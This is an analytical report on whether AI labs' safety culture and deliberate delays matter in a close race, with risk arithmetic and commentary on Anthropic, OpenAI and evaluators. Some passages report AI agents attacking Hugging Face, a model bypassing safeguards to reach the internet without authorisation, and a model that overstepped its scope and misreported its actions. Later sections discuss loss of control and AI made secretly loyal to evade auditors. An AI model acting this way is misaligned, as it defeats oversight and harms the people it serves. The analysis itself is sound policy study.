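Amodei gave no figure for the lead Anthropic lost, which was mostly commercial. Anthropic probably lost months of sales but much less of its technical lead, because its researchers could go on using the model. It may also have protected some of that technical lead, because rivals had fewer outputs to distil.

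OpenAI's delays, by contrast, followed security incidents involving its own models. In July, a swarm of its agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their cyber skills. OpenAI said in August that it had paused some reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks and had put its largest planned run on hold. In September, an internal model bypassed security safeguards and accessed the internet without authorisation. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded by delaying the training of its most powerful models. Bloomberg reported in November that OpenAI had only recently resumed, after cutting off the models' internet access.

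OpenAI also scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. It released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale in the meantime, so OpenAI gave up only an improvement. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* opens with better professional output and lower cost, which suggests that the two months also went into ordinary product work. OpenAI said the new model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of multistep professional work, at a fraction of the cost. If that is right, OpenAI stayed near the front despite the delay.

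### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic came closest to the textbook case of spending a lead when it moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted six weeks or more to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

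Amodei's description is fair if pretraining is what limits progress. At the usual pace of 15 points a year on Epoch's index, six weeks of progress adds 1.7 points, about the typical gain from one record-setting model to the next between late 2025 and April 2026. At twice that pace, it adds about 3.5 points.

But Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued small-scale research during the delay, so the January run can use methods that were not ready in November. If that research preserved half of the usual progress, a six-week delay would shorten its lead by three weeks. Over the preceding months, the company had also moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, to safety and related work, and it was moving more than 100 others. Those transfers could slow its capability research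 for longer than the delay does, depending on how long the staff stay. Anthropic said it would postpone the run again if its safety and security were still inadequate in January.

While the run was delayed, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and Google released Gemini 4 Neon. Google could therefore use the six weeks to gain on Anthropic. OpenAI had lost time to its own pauses in the autumn, and if it lost about as much as Anthropic, the gap between those two companies did not change.

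Anthropic also began a trial of a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it won't use that model for research meant to make later models more capable, though safety and security work can go ahead. Amodei presented this as a first small step towards a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which would set a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Such a wait uses up more of a lab's lead the more the new model speeds up research compared with the old one, which the staff can still use. If the new model makes research 10% faster, the lab loses a little over one day of lead by going 14 days without it. If it doubles the speed of research, the lab loses a week, and a 90-day wait would use up more than six weeks of lead for each generation of models. A wait of fixed length therefore uses up more of the lead as AI takes over more of the research, which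 is also when Amodei thinks people will most need the time.

### Was it culture?

In this report, culture explains a delay only if nothing outside the lab compelled it and a lab with different values would have acted differently. The pauses in August and September are weak evidence that culture explains the delays, because a company whose agents have broken into someone else's systems has to fear lawsuits, regulators and frightened customers whatever its values are. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as the second leading lab to reveal such a pause, after OpenAI. Two companies with different reputations therefore responded to similar trouble in much the same way.

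OpenAI may have scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra as ordinary quality control, since businesses don't want an agent that does things they haven't authorised. The decision still took some willingness to lose money, because OpenAI could have released the model with a warning. Nobody outside the company knows how close it came to releasing it.

Security gives a lab a selfish reason to wait. Suppose a theft would wipe out a four-month lead, and a month and a half of extra security work would reduce the chance of that theft by 40 percentage points. The work would save an expected 1.6 months of lead, slightly more than the time it took. If it reduced the chance by only 10 points, it would save about 12 days, and most of the delay would be a sacrifice. Anthropic has not published an estimate showing which case is closer to the truth. Its alignment work is harder to explain as self-interest, although a model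 that behaves badly is also harder to sell.

Anthropic's share sale also makes the delay harder to interpret. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, Anthropic listed among the risks to investors that it was delaying a new frontier base model by more than a month, and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Its shares began trading on 19 November, and 11 days later Amodei presented the delay in his essay as an example of responsible conduct. Tech Trenches sees this as part of a pattern in which Anthropic's warnings arrive alongside a product launch or a financing event.

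That pattern is weak evidence, because Anthropic had so many launches and financial events that almost any statement would have seemed well timed. Hardly a day between its release on 22 September and the start of trading was more than two and a half weeks from one of these events. The blog also reports that the shares rose about 7% on the morning of the essay. Its author accepts that the cause may have been the stock's addition to global indexes, which forced some funds to buy that day.

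Anthropic also had a political motive, and Amodei was open about it. He wrote that the company had acted "as a demonstration of our belief" in the principles he wanted Congress to enact. A new Congress was about to take office, and demands for restrictions on AI were growing. A company that wants to shape a law benefits from appearing to obey it already. But this does not make the sacrifice insincere, because a lab that really wanted the law would behave the same way.

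Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic gave up a lot through its decisions, but that other considerations sometimes left it little choice, in ways the public could not see. Calvin criticized what Anthropic was doing at the same time, listing deals for $500 billion of computing power, a team designing the company's own chips and heavy spending on using AI to speed up its research. A lab can give up six weeks of its lead while buying the means to regain more than that. Amodei replied that these activities were ordinary business and predated his call for a slower pace.

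The Mythos restriction and the pretraining delay remain the best evidence that culture mattered. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern that one had occurred prompted the delay. No law required Anthropic to keep Mythos from paying customers for four months, and he listed that decision among nine that he said had cost the company commercially. Anthropic could have released the model with weaker safeguards, and it could have started its training run in November without anyone outside the company knowing it had considered waiting.

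### Can outsiders check a delay?

Because Anthropic delayed pretraining without outside pressure, the delay is good evidence of culture but hard to verify. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. Anthropic also decides when its security and alignment are good enough to end the delay. Tech Trenches still believes that the company moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

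A commenter on LessWrong asked whether the pause might be "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks on their later training anyway. Anthropic did complete one of its unreleased models in September or October, which gives the suspicion some support. But a gap between large runs would be normal for any lab, so the timing fits an honest delay equally well. Another commenter replied that if the company were using a public promise as cover, someone inside would probably expose it.

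OpenAI's shelved model is easier to check in one respect, since customers could see that GPT-6.1 never went on sale. But they couldn't tell whether it was as flawed as OpenAI said, or how much of the later work went into repairing it. Outsiders could see more of Mythos, because partners had it for months before the public did.

The 14-day wait is the hardest to confirm. Anthropic decides which research counts as making models more capable and which counts as making them safer, and the same experiment can do both. Tech Trenches complains that nobody has committed to checking the 14 days or publishing a log of the work that used the new model.

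In September, Amodei proposed to solve this problem with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have the same kind of access as employees. He called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and Anthropic has since begun working with some. An evaluator who could read the training schedule and the records of what each group of chips did could confirm most of the six-week delay. Whether Anthropic would have trained the model in November is harder to establish, but old plans and messages would help.

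METR's researchers had some access of this kind, but their review ended on 29 October, before the delay was due to begin. Mowshowitz says Anthropic and OpenAI have both given evaluators some access, but not the full access the companies promised, because they also have intellectual property to protect.

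## What can one lab's culture change in a close race?

A careful lab's delay, even one that outside evaluators have fully confirmed, may achieve little if rivals are only weeks or a few months behind. Once rivals have the same capability, their choices matter more than the careful lab's. On this view, overall risk depends mostly on the least careful developer.

The argument is stronger for some kinds of harm than for others. It also covers only what a lab does with its own systems, but a lab may be able to change what its rivals do with theirs.

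### An example with five labs

Suppose five labs build equally capable systems within a few months of one another, and each system has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If a failure at any one lab is enough, the chance of a catastrophe is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

If one lab halves its own risk to 5%, the total falls to 37.7%. If it removes its risk completely, or never builds the system, the total is still 34.4%.

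Real labs are unlikely to be equally careful, so the table also includes a case with four careful labs at 2% and a careless one at 30%. In the last row, a single good defence protects everyone, so the overall risk equals that of the best-defended lab.

| Situation | Risk before | Risk after one lab halves its own |
|---|---|---|
| Any failure is enough; all five labs at 10% | 41.0% | 37.7% |
| Any failure is enough; a careful lab improves from 2% to 1% | 35.4% | 34.8% |
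| Any failure is enough; the careless lab improves from 30% to 15% | 35.4% | 21.6% |
| The best-defended lab protects the rest; all five labs at 10% | 10% | 5% |

In the mixed group, a change in the careless lab's culture has about twenty times the effect of the same proportional change at a careful lab. So one lab's culture can be decisive even in a close race, but it would probably be the least careful lab's.

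In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished protection that depends on the weakest effort from protection that depends on the best one. Flood defences around an island are only as good as their lowest stretch, but one accurate interceptor is enough to stop a single missile. Some AI dangers are partly like the missile. If a lab's model finds flaws in widely used software, the lab can help repair them before anyone exploits them with a less guarded model. Anthropic gave Mythos to cyber defenders first for this reason. This works only if the repairs reach most users within the few weeks or months before rivals catch up. Loss of control looks more like the flood, since nobody has shown that one lab's AI could reliably stop another lab's from escaping.

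The 41% figure also holds only if the labs fail independently. If all five use the same training method and it has a hidden fault, they may fail together. The total would then be close to 10%, but extra care at one lab would hardly change it, because the other four would still fail.

A lab can lower the total risk more by influencing its rivals than by reducing its own risk. If it leaves its own risk at 10% and gets the other four labs to halve theirs, the total falls from 41% to 26.7%. Getting two of them to halve their risk helps about as much as removing its own. The value of a careful lab in a close race therefore depends largely on whether it can influence others.

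### What a lab can still do when its rivals are close

A lab's own behaviour still matters for harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice or faulty code. If its systems do 30% of all the work that AI does and it halves the harm per task, total harm falls by 15% whatever its rivals do. Its behaviour matters less for deliberate misuse, because people it turns away can try the lab with the weakest safeguards. Constantin reports that, according to Amodei, Anthropic has seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. Such refusals stop only people who give up or can't find an equally good model.

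A lab can also publish its safety methods. In a close race, a method that works on its newest model will probably work on its rivals' similar models, whereas a lab that was years ahead might publish solutions to problems its rivals didn't have yet. But a careless lab has little reason to adopt a method that makes its models slower or more expensive. Methods that improve the product spread more easily, but they can also speed up the race. For example, safety researchers helped develop training on human ratings, which made chatbots good enough to sell.

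A careful lab can give regulators evidence that its rivals would prefer to keep private. Amodei has written that when few policymakers wanted to regulate AI, many safety advocates, including Anthropic, concentrated on transparency laws and other measures that would show the world what was coming. He conceded that these were not enough. But such laws can still affect a careless lab, because they apply to it whether or not it wants to follow another lab's example. Lawfare quotes him as saying that AI will need both voluntary steps by companies and government actions "that bind everyone". In the five-lab example, a law that halved every lab's risk would reduce the total risk from 41% to 22.6%.

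METR's review of Anthropic shows how such evidence reaches the public. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the review found AI had greatly sped up the company's work, which made people in the field worry about how close the top companies were to recursive self-improvement. METR could do the review because Anthropic let its evaluators in, but the worry extended to other top companies.

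Finally, a lab can propose limits that apply to several developers at once. This changes the calculation of how long a delay can postpone a danger. If a group of labs stops together for *D* months,

postponement = the smaller of *D* and the group's lead over the nearest developer outside it

An agreement among all the leading American labs could delay a danger by at most their lead over Chinese labs, roughly five to nine months. If one of them refused, the delay could again be no longer than the gap between that lab and the others.

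Amodei recognised this in September, when he wrote that slowing down within democracies "will be limited by the lead" over authoritarian states (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Within nine hours of his essay's publication, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed it in some form. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that failing to do so would show they were only trying to capture their regulators.

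Labs can endorse a slower pace much more easily than they can agree on one. Anthropic had already called for a coordinated pause in June, but The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* pointed out that labs had no way to confirm that their rivals had stopped, no agreed threshold for progress that was too fast, and no body with the standing to call a pause. Companies that agree to hold back products may also break antitrust law, so Amodei wants the government to help. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected in Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere would be among the companies left out, but his concern is reasonable, since an agreement that protects the public from a dangerous model can also protect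 its members from competitors.

### The Race to the Top

Amodei calls his strategy for influencing rivals the Race to the Top. A lab shows that a responsible practice is possible, and competition for staff and customers then pushes other labs to adopt it. Amodei says this does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But the lab does have to stay close enough to the front for people to care what it does.

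Amodei's main example is hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice. When one of them accepts, Amodei asks the person to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. After a few candidates do this, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

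The mechanism is plausible because the leading labs compete for the same small group of researchers. It works best when several labs offer similar pay, equipment and models, since a candidate can then choose on values without giving up much else. But Amodei names no practice that spread this way and no company that changed its mind, so outsiders can't check how often it happens. Mowshowitz also points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise whatever it is known for, which would give its rivals a false idea of what researchers care about.

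Customers can also reward labs for not copying a more cautious competitor. Amodei says that Anthropic's biological safeguards are so strict that biologists joke about them, and that rivals sometimes use this as a selling point against the company.

Amodei accepts that the strategy works better for the leading company, which can push the others harder to improve, though he says in a footnote that it still works to some extent from behind. He also accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field. So a careful lab has the most influence over its rivals' safety when it leads, but that is also when it accelerates them the most.

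In a close race, a lab three weeks behind the leader can still hire well, publish relevant research and lose little of its influence. A lab two years behind would have more trouble, because its rivals could dismiss its practices as suited only to weaker models. The case for staying near the front is therefore much stronger than the case for being first by a few weeks.

### Have rivals copied Anthropic?

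Safety frameworks are the best-known example. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, which committed it to stronger safeguards as its models reached certain danger thresholds. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The three documents have much in common, and the order in which they appeared fits Amodei's account.

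The timing has other explanations, though. A nonprofit team that later became METR had helped develop the idea and was promoting it to several labs. The British government had also asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks. Anthropic's example probably made the idea easier to accept, but nobody can say how much later the others would have acted without it.

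Weaker promises may spread in the same way. By October 2024, Anthropic's policy included an exception for cases where rivals are less careful, and OpenAI added a similar one six months later. Whether or not OpenAI copied it, the two policies became more alike because both became less demanding.

The evidence on embedded evaluators is better because the events happened quickly and in public. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like access", comparing them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI had not announced such a plan before, so its promise was almost certainly a response to Anthropic's.

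When the two labs came to put the promise into practice, both first sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, but Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI announced a programme with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those that Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, accepted at OpenAI.

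| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| What it can see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can see | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems |
| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No internal Slack messages; OpenAI must know before substantive talks with staff it has not approved |
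| What the company can withhold | Narrowly defined details, though METR may question this in public | Confidential details, though Apollo may explain how this affects its conclusions |

Apollo's right to describe its own limits is valuable, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls OpenAI's agreement to this right an essential part of the pilot. But Apollo can't publish anything it learns solely from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers so.

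Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme and the choice of evaluators but concluded that it did not meet Altman's promise. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had fired along with two other safety employees, called the September statement an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon. He may be bitter about being fired, but the written terms support his description of the gap. OpenAI told NPR, in a report carried by Boise State Public Radio, that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

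Anthropic has not given every evaluator full access either. METR is in the highest of Anthropic's three access tiers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest, where evaluators investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI also had reasons to act that were unrelated to Anthropic. Its agents' attack on Hugging Face had frightened the public and legislators, and California sued the company around the time of the announcement, accusing it of putting growth ahead of safety. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of 29 September in which companies accepted independent assessments. OpenAI did not mention Altman's promise. However, Anthropic's commitment may have influenced the accord, which came 17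 days later.

Anthropic's example probably changed when OpenAI acted and what it promised, but it had much less influence on what OpenAI delivered. Rivals can copy an announcement within hours, but they can spend months negotiating the details of the practice while few outsiders pay attention. If employee-like access would have halved a lab's risk and the narrower programme removes only a tenth of it, the gain in the five-lab example falls from 3.3 percentage points to 0.7.

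### The case against a careful competitor

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's attempt to build superintelligence encourages other labs to do the same, while its safety practices encourage them to be more careful. His main objection is that this is a bad tradeoff, because even Anthropic's practices fall far short of what superintelligence would require.

A lab that joins a race lowers the total risk only if it reduces its rivals' risk by more than it adds. Suppose four labs are already racing, each with a 10% risk, for a total of 34.4%. If the others stay at 10%, a fifth lab with a 5% risk raises the total to 37.7%. To offset its own risk, it has to reduce each rival's risk from 10% to about 8.8%. If its arrival instead makes the others hurry and raises their risk to 12%, the total becomes 43%.

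The newcomer does better if it takes the place of a less careful lab. If its researchers, investors and customers would otherwise have gone to a fifth lab with a 10% risk, the careful lab reduces the total risk from 41% to 37.7%. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the newcomer, so people who agree about everything Anthropic has done can still disagree about whether it should exist.

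The other objection is that a Race to the Top can raise other labs only to the leading lab's standard. Even if every rival copied a lab with a 5% risk, five such labs would still have a total risk of 22.6%.

Critics found support for this in October, when *Politico* published a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) explains that the company had long justified its place at the frontier partly by the influence it would have in Washington. He argues that it had used that influence to propose a bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which was already before Congress. The draft would arguably have made it harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model.

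Mowshowitz writes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft required more transparency than the FRONTIER Act but had weaker enforcement and overrode more state laws. He quotes a milder verdict from Charlie Bullock, who gave Anthropic some credit for proposing a reasonable bill when other frontier labs had not. Bullock thought the draft had better rules for auditors but gave the government almost no power to write further rules and less power to order an emergency shutdown. He added that a company might have good reason to limit those powers if it feared a president would abuse them.

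Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company had put its earlier proposals into legal language in the draft and left out some of what it would eventually like in law. Some of Amodei's ideas for slowing AI were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that even a first offer affects where negotiations end up.

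Six weeks later, Amodei asked for more in his November essay, writing that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas. The criticism may have changed Anthropic's position, or the company may have intended to ask for more all along. His proposals were also more detailed than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further and ban AI too powerful for people to control.

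### How Anthropic's defenders can reply

Amodei replies that stopping would not remove the danger, since authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He also argues that how developers build AI matters as much as whether they build it.

A stronger reply is that if a careful lab can postpone a danger by only a few weeks because its rivals are right behind it, its own research can hardly have brought the danger forward by more than a few weeks either. Critics who say that Anthropic's restraint is futile but that its speeding up of AI development is serious have to explain the difference.

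Critics can offer two explanations. Small accelerations add up over many generations of models, especially if rivals learn from each one. A successful competitor can also persuade investors to put more money into every lab, which speeds up the whole field. Defenders can reply that safety practices also add up when they spread from one generation of models to the next. The overall effect therefore depends on whether rivals react more strongly to Anthropic's capabilities or to its safety practices. OpenAI's reaction to the evaluators shows that rivals can respond to safety practices, but no one has measured the two effects on the same scale.

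### When competition wears down every lab

Even if every lab started out careful, competition could gradually change them. Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes one way this might happen. In his scenario, AI becomes very good at pursuing goals people can measure, but less good at pursuing what they really want. A police force might use it to reduce reported crimes without making anyone safer, or a company might use it to raise reported customer satisfaction without improving customers' lives. Organisations that use such systems outcompete those that don't, and people slowly lose the ability to steer the world, without any single disaster that would make them stop.

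Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, told a similar story in 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. Companies replace their managers with AI because those that do grow faster. They trade more and more with each other, and their goals gradually lose contact with human welfare. By the time people agree that something has gone wrong, the companies control too much of what everyone depends on. The companies eventually use up resources that people need to survive, such as clean water.

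Critch's central claim is that such a process does not depend on any one company. If one lab refuses to sell an AI manager, its customers buy one elsewhere, and the outcome is the same. This is a stronger version of the argument about the least careful lab, because it doesn't require any lab to be reckless. Each lab can respond sensibly to its competitors and still contribute to a result none of them wants.

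A small growth disadvantage is enough to produce this effect if the race lasts long enough. Suppose a careful lab and a careless lab start with equal shares of the market. The careful lab's revenue doubles each year, while the careless lab's grows 2.5-fold. After five years the careful lab has about a quarter of the market, and after ten it has less than a tenth. Its culture may be intact, but it governs only a small part of the industry. The lab could avoid this decline by relaxing its standards a little each year, but it would eventually lose its culture.

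Labs may also keep up the appearance of a safety practice after it stops serving its purpose, much as the police force in Christiano's example improves its crime figures. Mowshowitz worries that a lab such as xAI or Meta could easily write risk reports that met a legal requirement but revealed little. He says that Anthropic already has one safety document for California's law and another that reflects how it actually makes decisions.

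But the growth rates in the example are assumptions. Careful labs might grow just as fast if customers pay more for AI that does what they ask, and a serious accident could ruin a careless competitor. People could also use AI to notice that competition was harming them and to negotiate a way out. Critch's story is less likely if AI systems reliably serve the people who use them, because owners who saw the danger would have good reason to ask their systems for help. It could still happen if each owner gains by being the last to stop.

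This kind of failure takes time, so it would happen mainly in a slow takeoff in which no lab gets far ahead. Government rules could help by requiring every lab to take the same care and accept the slower growth that comes with it. If the careless lab had to meet the same standard and also only doubled each year, the careful lab would keep its half of the market. A foreign lab that the rules did not cover would still grow two and a half times a year.

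## If one lab pulled far ahead, would its culture decide the outcome?

Competition can't erode a lab's culture if the lab has no close competitors. Suppose the careful lab is a year ahead when its AI takes over most of the research, and takeoff then lasts six months. The lab would finish takeoff half a year before its nearest rival began. No other company could sell what the lab held back, and legislatures often need more than six months to pass a law. If the lab could also turn its lead into a decisive strategic advantage, its values and habits would seem to determine how carefully it tested its systems, when it stopped and what it did with its power.

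Some people who worry about AI hope for a modest version of this. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls it Plan C. Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes and criticises the plan in *Contra Scott on SURA*. Companies that take alignment seriously would first widen their lead over those that don't. When AI was about to become dangerously superintelligent, they would pause together, put all their effort into making one system safe, and release it just before the others caught up.

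In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer CA23 (2026) infers a similar plan from Anthropic's conduct. CA23 describes the plan as ending in a "pivotal act", a single step drastic enough to end the danger from other AI projects. CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead to use for safety, so a lead of a year is a generous assumption.

Even with a year's lead, the lab's culture might not decide the outcome. The lab might be unable to steer its AI, a few executives might overrule everyone else, a government might step in, or the culture might change along the way.

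### If nobody can steer the AI

A lab's values affect what its AI does only if the lab can train the AI to do what the lab intends. Barnett and Scher consider loss of control the default outcome if developers build superintelligence soon, because developers barely understand how these systems work and cannot reliably steer them. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state the same conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If they are right, the outcome would be the same whatever the culture of the lab that built the superintelligence.

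How much culture matters for safety therefore depends on how difficult alignment is. Suppose a lab keeps control of its AI only if it does at least *N* months of safety work before it finishes takeoff. The careless lab does one month of work, and the careful lab uses its whole lead and does twelve. If *N* is below one month, both succeed. If it is above twelve, both fail. So

effect of culture on safety = probability that *N* is between 1 and 12 months

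Nobody knows *N*, so the table uses invented numbers to show three possible beliefs about it. The last column also assumes that a lab in control of its AI has an 80% chance of using its power well if it is careful and a 50% chance if it is careless.

| Chance that *N* is under 1 month / 1 to 12 months / over 12 months | Careless lab keeps control | Careful lab keeps control | Difference in control | Difference in chance of a good outcome |
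|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably easy: 80% / 15% / 5% | 80% | 95% | 15 points | 36 points |
| Middling: 25% / 50% / 25% | 25% | 75% | 50 points | 47.5 points |
| Probably very hard: 2% / 8% / 90% | 2% | 10% | 8 points | 7 points |

Culture matters most for safety when alignment is moderately hard. When alignment is easy, even a careless lab usually keeps control, but culture still matters a lot for how the lab uses its power. When alignment is very hard, culture makes little difference to whether the lab keeps control or how it uses its power. A shorter lead also narrows the range of difficulty in which care helps. With a lead of three months instead of twelve, the careful lab would do better than the careless one only if *N* were between one and three.

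Barnett and Scher's estimate is far outside this range because they think the necessary understanding could take decades of dedicated research. Christiano is nearer the middle. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a 50% chance of disaster if developers go as fast as they can, and wants them to pause progress on frontier algorithms until their security and alignment are ready.

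The model assumes that a lab can tell when it has done enough. A careful lab that misread its own tests might stop after three months of work on a problem that needs ten, and fail like the careless one. The model also leaves out the option of not building. If *N* is decades, a leader that refused to go through takeoff would still prevent disaster for as long as its lead lasted, and perhaps longer if it used the year to persuade governments to stop everyone else. People who think alignment is nearly impossible therefore have good reason to care whether the leader would stop, even if they don't care what it would do with its power.

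### Power in a few hands

Staff influence a lab because it needs them. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The staff could reverse the decision because the company would have been worth little without them. But the board they overruled was supposed to guard the company's mission, so staff power doesn't always favour caution.

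In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse an order. Leaders who could replace these people with loyal AI systems would no longer need anyone's consent. A very small group could then seize power, even in an established democracy, and the risk is greatest if one project is far ahead of the rest.

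Suppose an improper order needs the help of 30 employees, each with an independent 10% chance of refusing or reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is 96%. If the order needs only three people, the chance is 27%. If AI systems can carry it out alone, only those systems can refuse it. Anthropic says Claude wrote over 90% of its codebase in September (The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, 2026). People still decide what to build, so they are less replaceable than this figure suggests.

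In Forethought's example of how a lab might lose this check, the lab trains an AI to replace its senior engineers and to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions too, but managers successfully argue that this would hurt productivity. Nobody is plotting anything at this stage, but someone in charge could later order the AI to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to them. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, some of which might end up controlling military equipment.

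Auditors might not find such a loyalty if their AI were much weaker than the lab's. The large lead that was supposed to make the careful lab's values powerful would therefore also help a dishonest executive avoid discovery. Executives could also gain exclusive use of the strongest systems. As these systems become more dangerous, a lab will probably restrict its employees' access, while its chief executive could ask for unmonitored access, arguing that monitoring slows the work or creates legal risk.

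Forethought's scenarios are illustrations without probabilities, and they involve AI far more capable than today's. But they show that the values of a thousand employees may matter less than the values of three executives and the rules that bind them. Dean Ball, a policy writer who joined OpenAI in 2026, predicts in Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World* that labs' internal governance will matter more to the future of AI than most people realise.

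### When a government steps in

If a lab were a year ahead in a technology that could overpower states, its own government would not leave it alone. Christiano estimates about a one-in-three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. A government that believed him would be unlikely to leave the decisions to a company. Barnett and Scher expect governments to become more involved as AI gains military and economic importance, and they have seen no credible story in which light regulation of private labs remains stable.

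If a government only forbids certain releases, the lab's values still govern everything else the lab does. If it directs the work through contracts or orders, its aims replace the lab's wherever the two conflict. If it merges the leading labs into a national project, the lab's culture survives only in the people and systems that the project takes over. According to Forethought, centralisation could give the project a lead of many years, so a takeover might lengthen the lead while removing the culture that was supposed to make that lead valuable.

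Barnett and Scher rate the danger of losing control as high under both a US national project and today's light regulation. They judge that a national project would reduce the risk of misuse from high to low but raise the risks of war and of a harmful regime becoming permanent from medium to high. In their view, replacing a lab's judgement with a government's would change which disasters are likely but would not make the project safe.

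There is evidence that a lab can hold to its values under government pressure on a specific point. In a post reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, Amodei says he risked Anthropic's future by refusing to allow its models in autonomous weapons in the face of legal sanctions, and that no other AI company did the same. But the government could then turn to other labs with similar models. If Anthropic were a year ahead, its refusal would matter more, and the government would have a much stronger reason to take control of the company.

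When a CBS interviewer asked Amodei if he would give up the technology to the government, he said he would want "the right combination of governments", because a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company could. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* reprints the exchange, in which he suggests some form of joint oversight and says that it would take years to set up. If takeoff lasted six months, governments would have to create such a body before takeoff began.

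### How secrecy, money and speed could change a lab

A lab's culture at the end of a takeoff may differ from the one people admired at the start. A lab that wants to protect a large lead has to keep secrets, often from its own staff, and staff can't object to work they don't know about.

The Manhattan Project shows that a secret project can continue after people's reasons for joining it no longer apply. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. In late 1944, when it was clear that Germany wasn't close to building one, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but the project continued. In July 1945, about 70 scientists at its Chicago laboratory petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had first rejected published surrender terms. The first bomb fell less than three weeks later, before the petition had reached him.

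Money can change a lab too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei believes what he says about danger, but argues that his concern comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". An OpenAI employee who posts as roon observed that organisations building AI end up trying to bring it about faster, whatever their original goal. A lab can also become less careful without anyone changing their mind, if cautious employees resign and ambitious ones stay.

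A lab with a year's lead has less need to cut corners than one that is three weeks ahead. Anthropic postponed its next training run in the same month it went public. The evidence for drift at AI labs is mostly anecdotal, and none of it comes from a lab with a year's lead.

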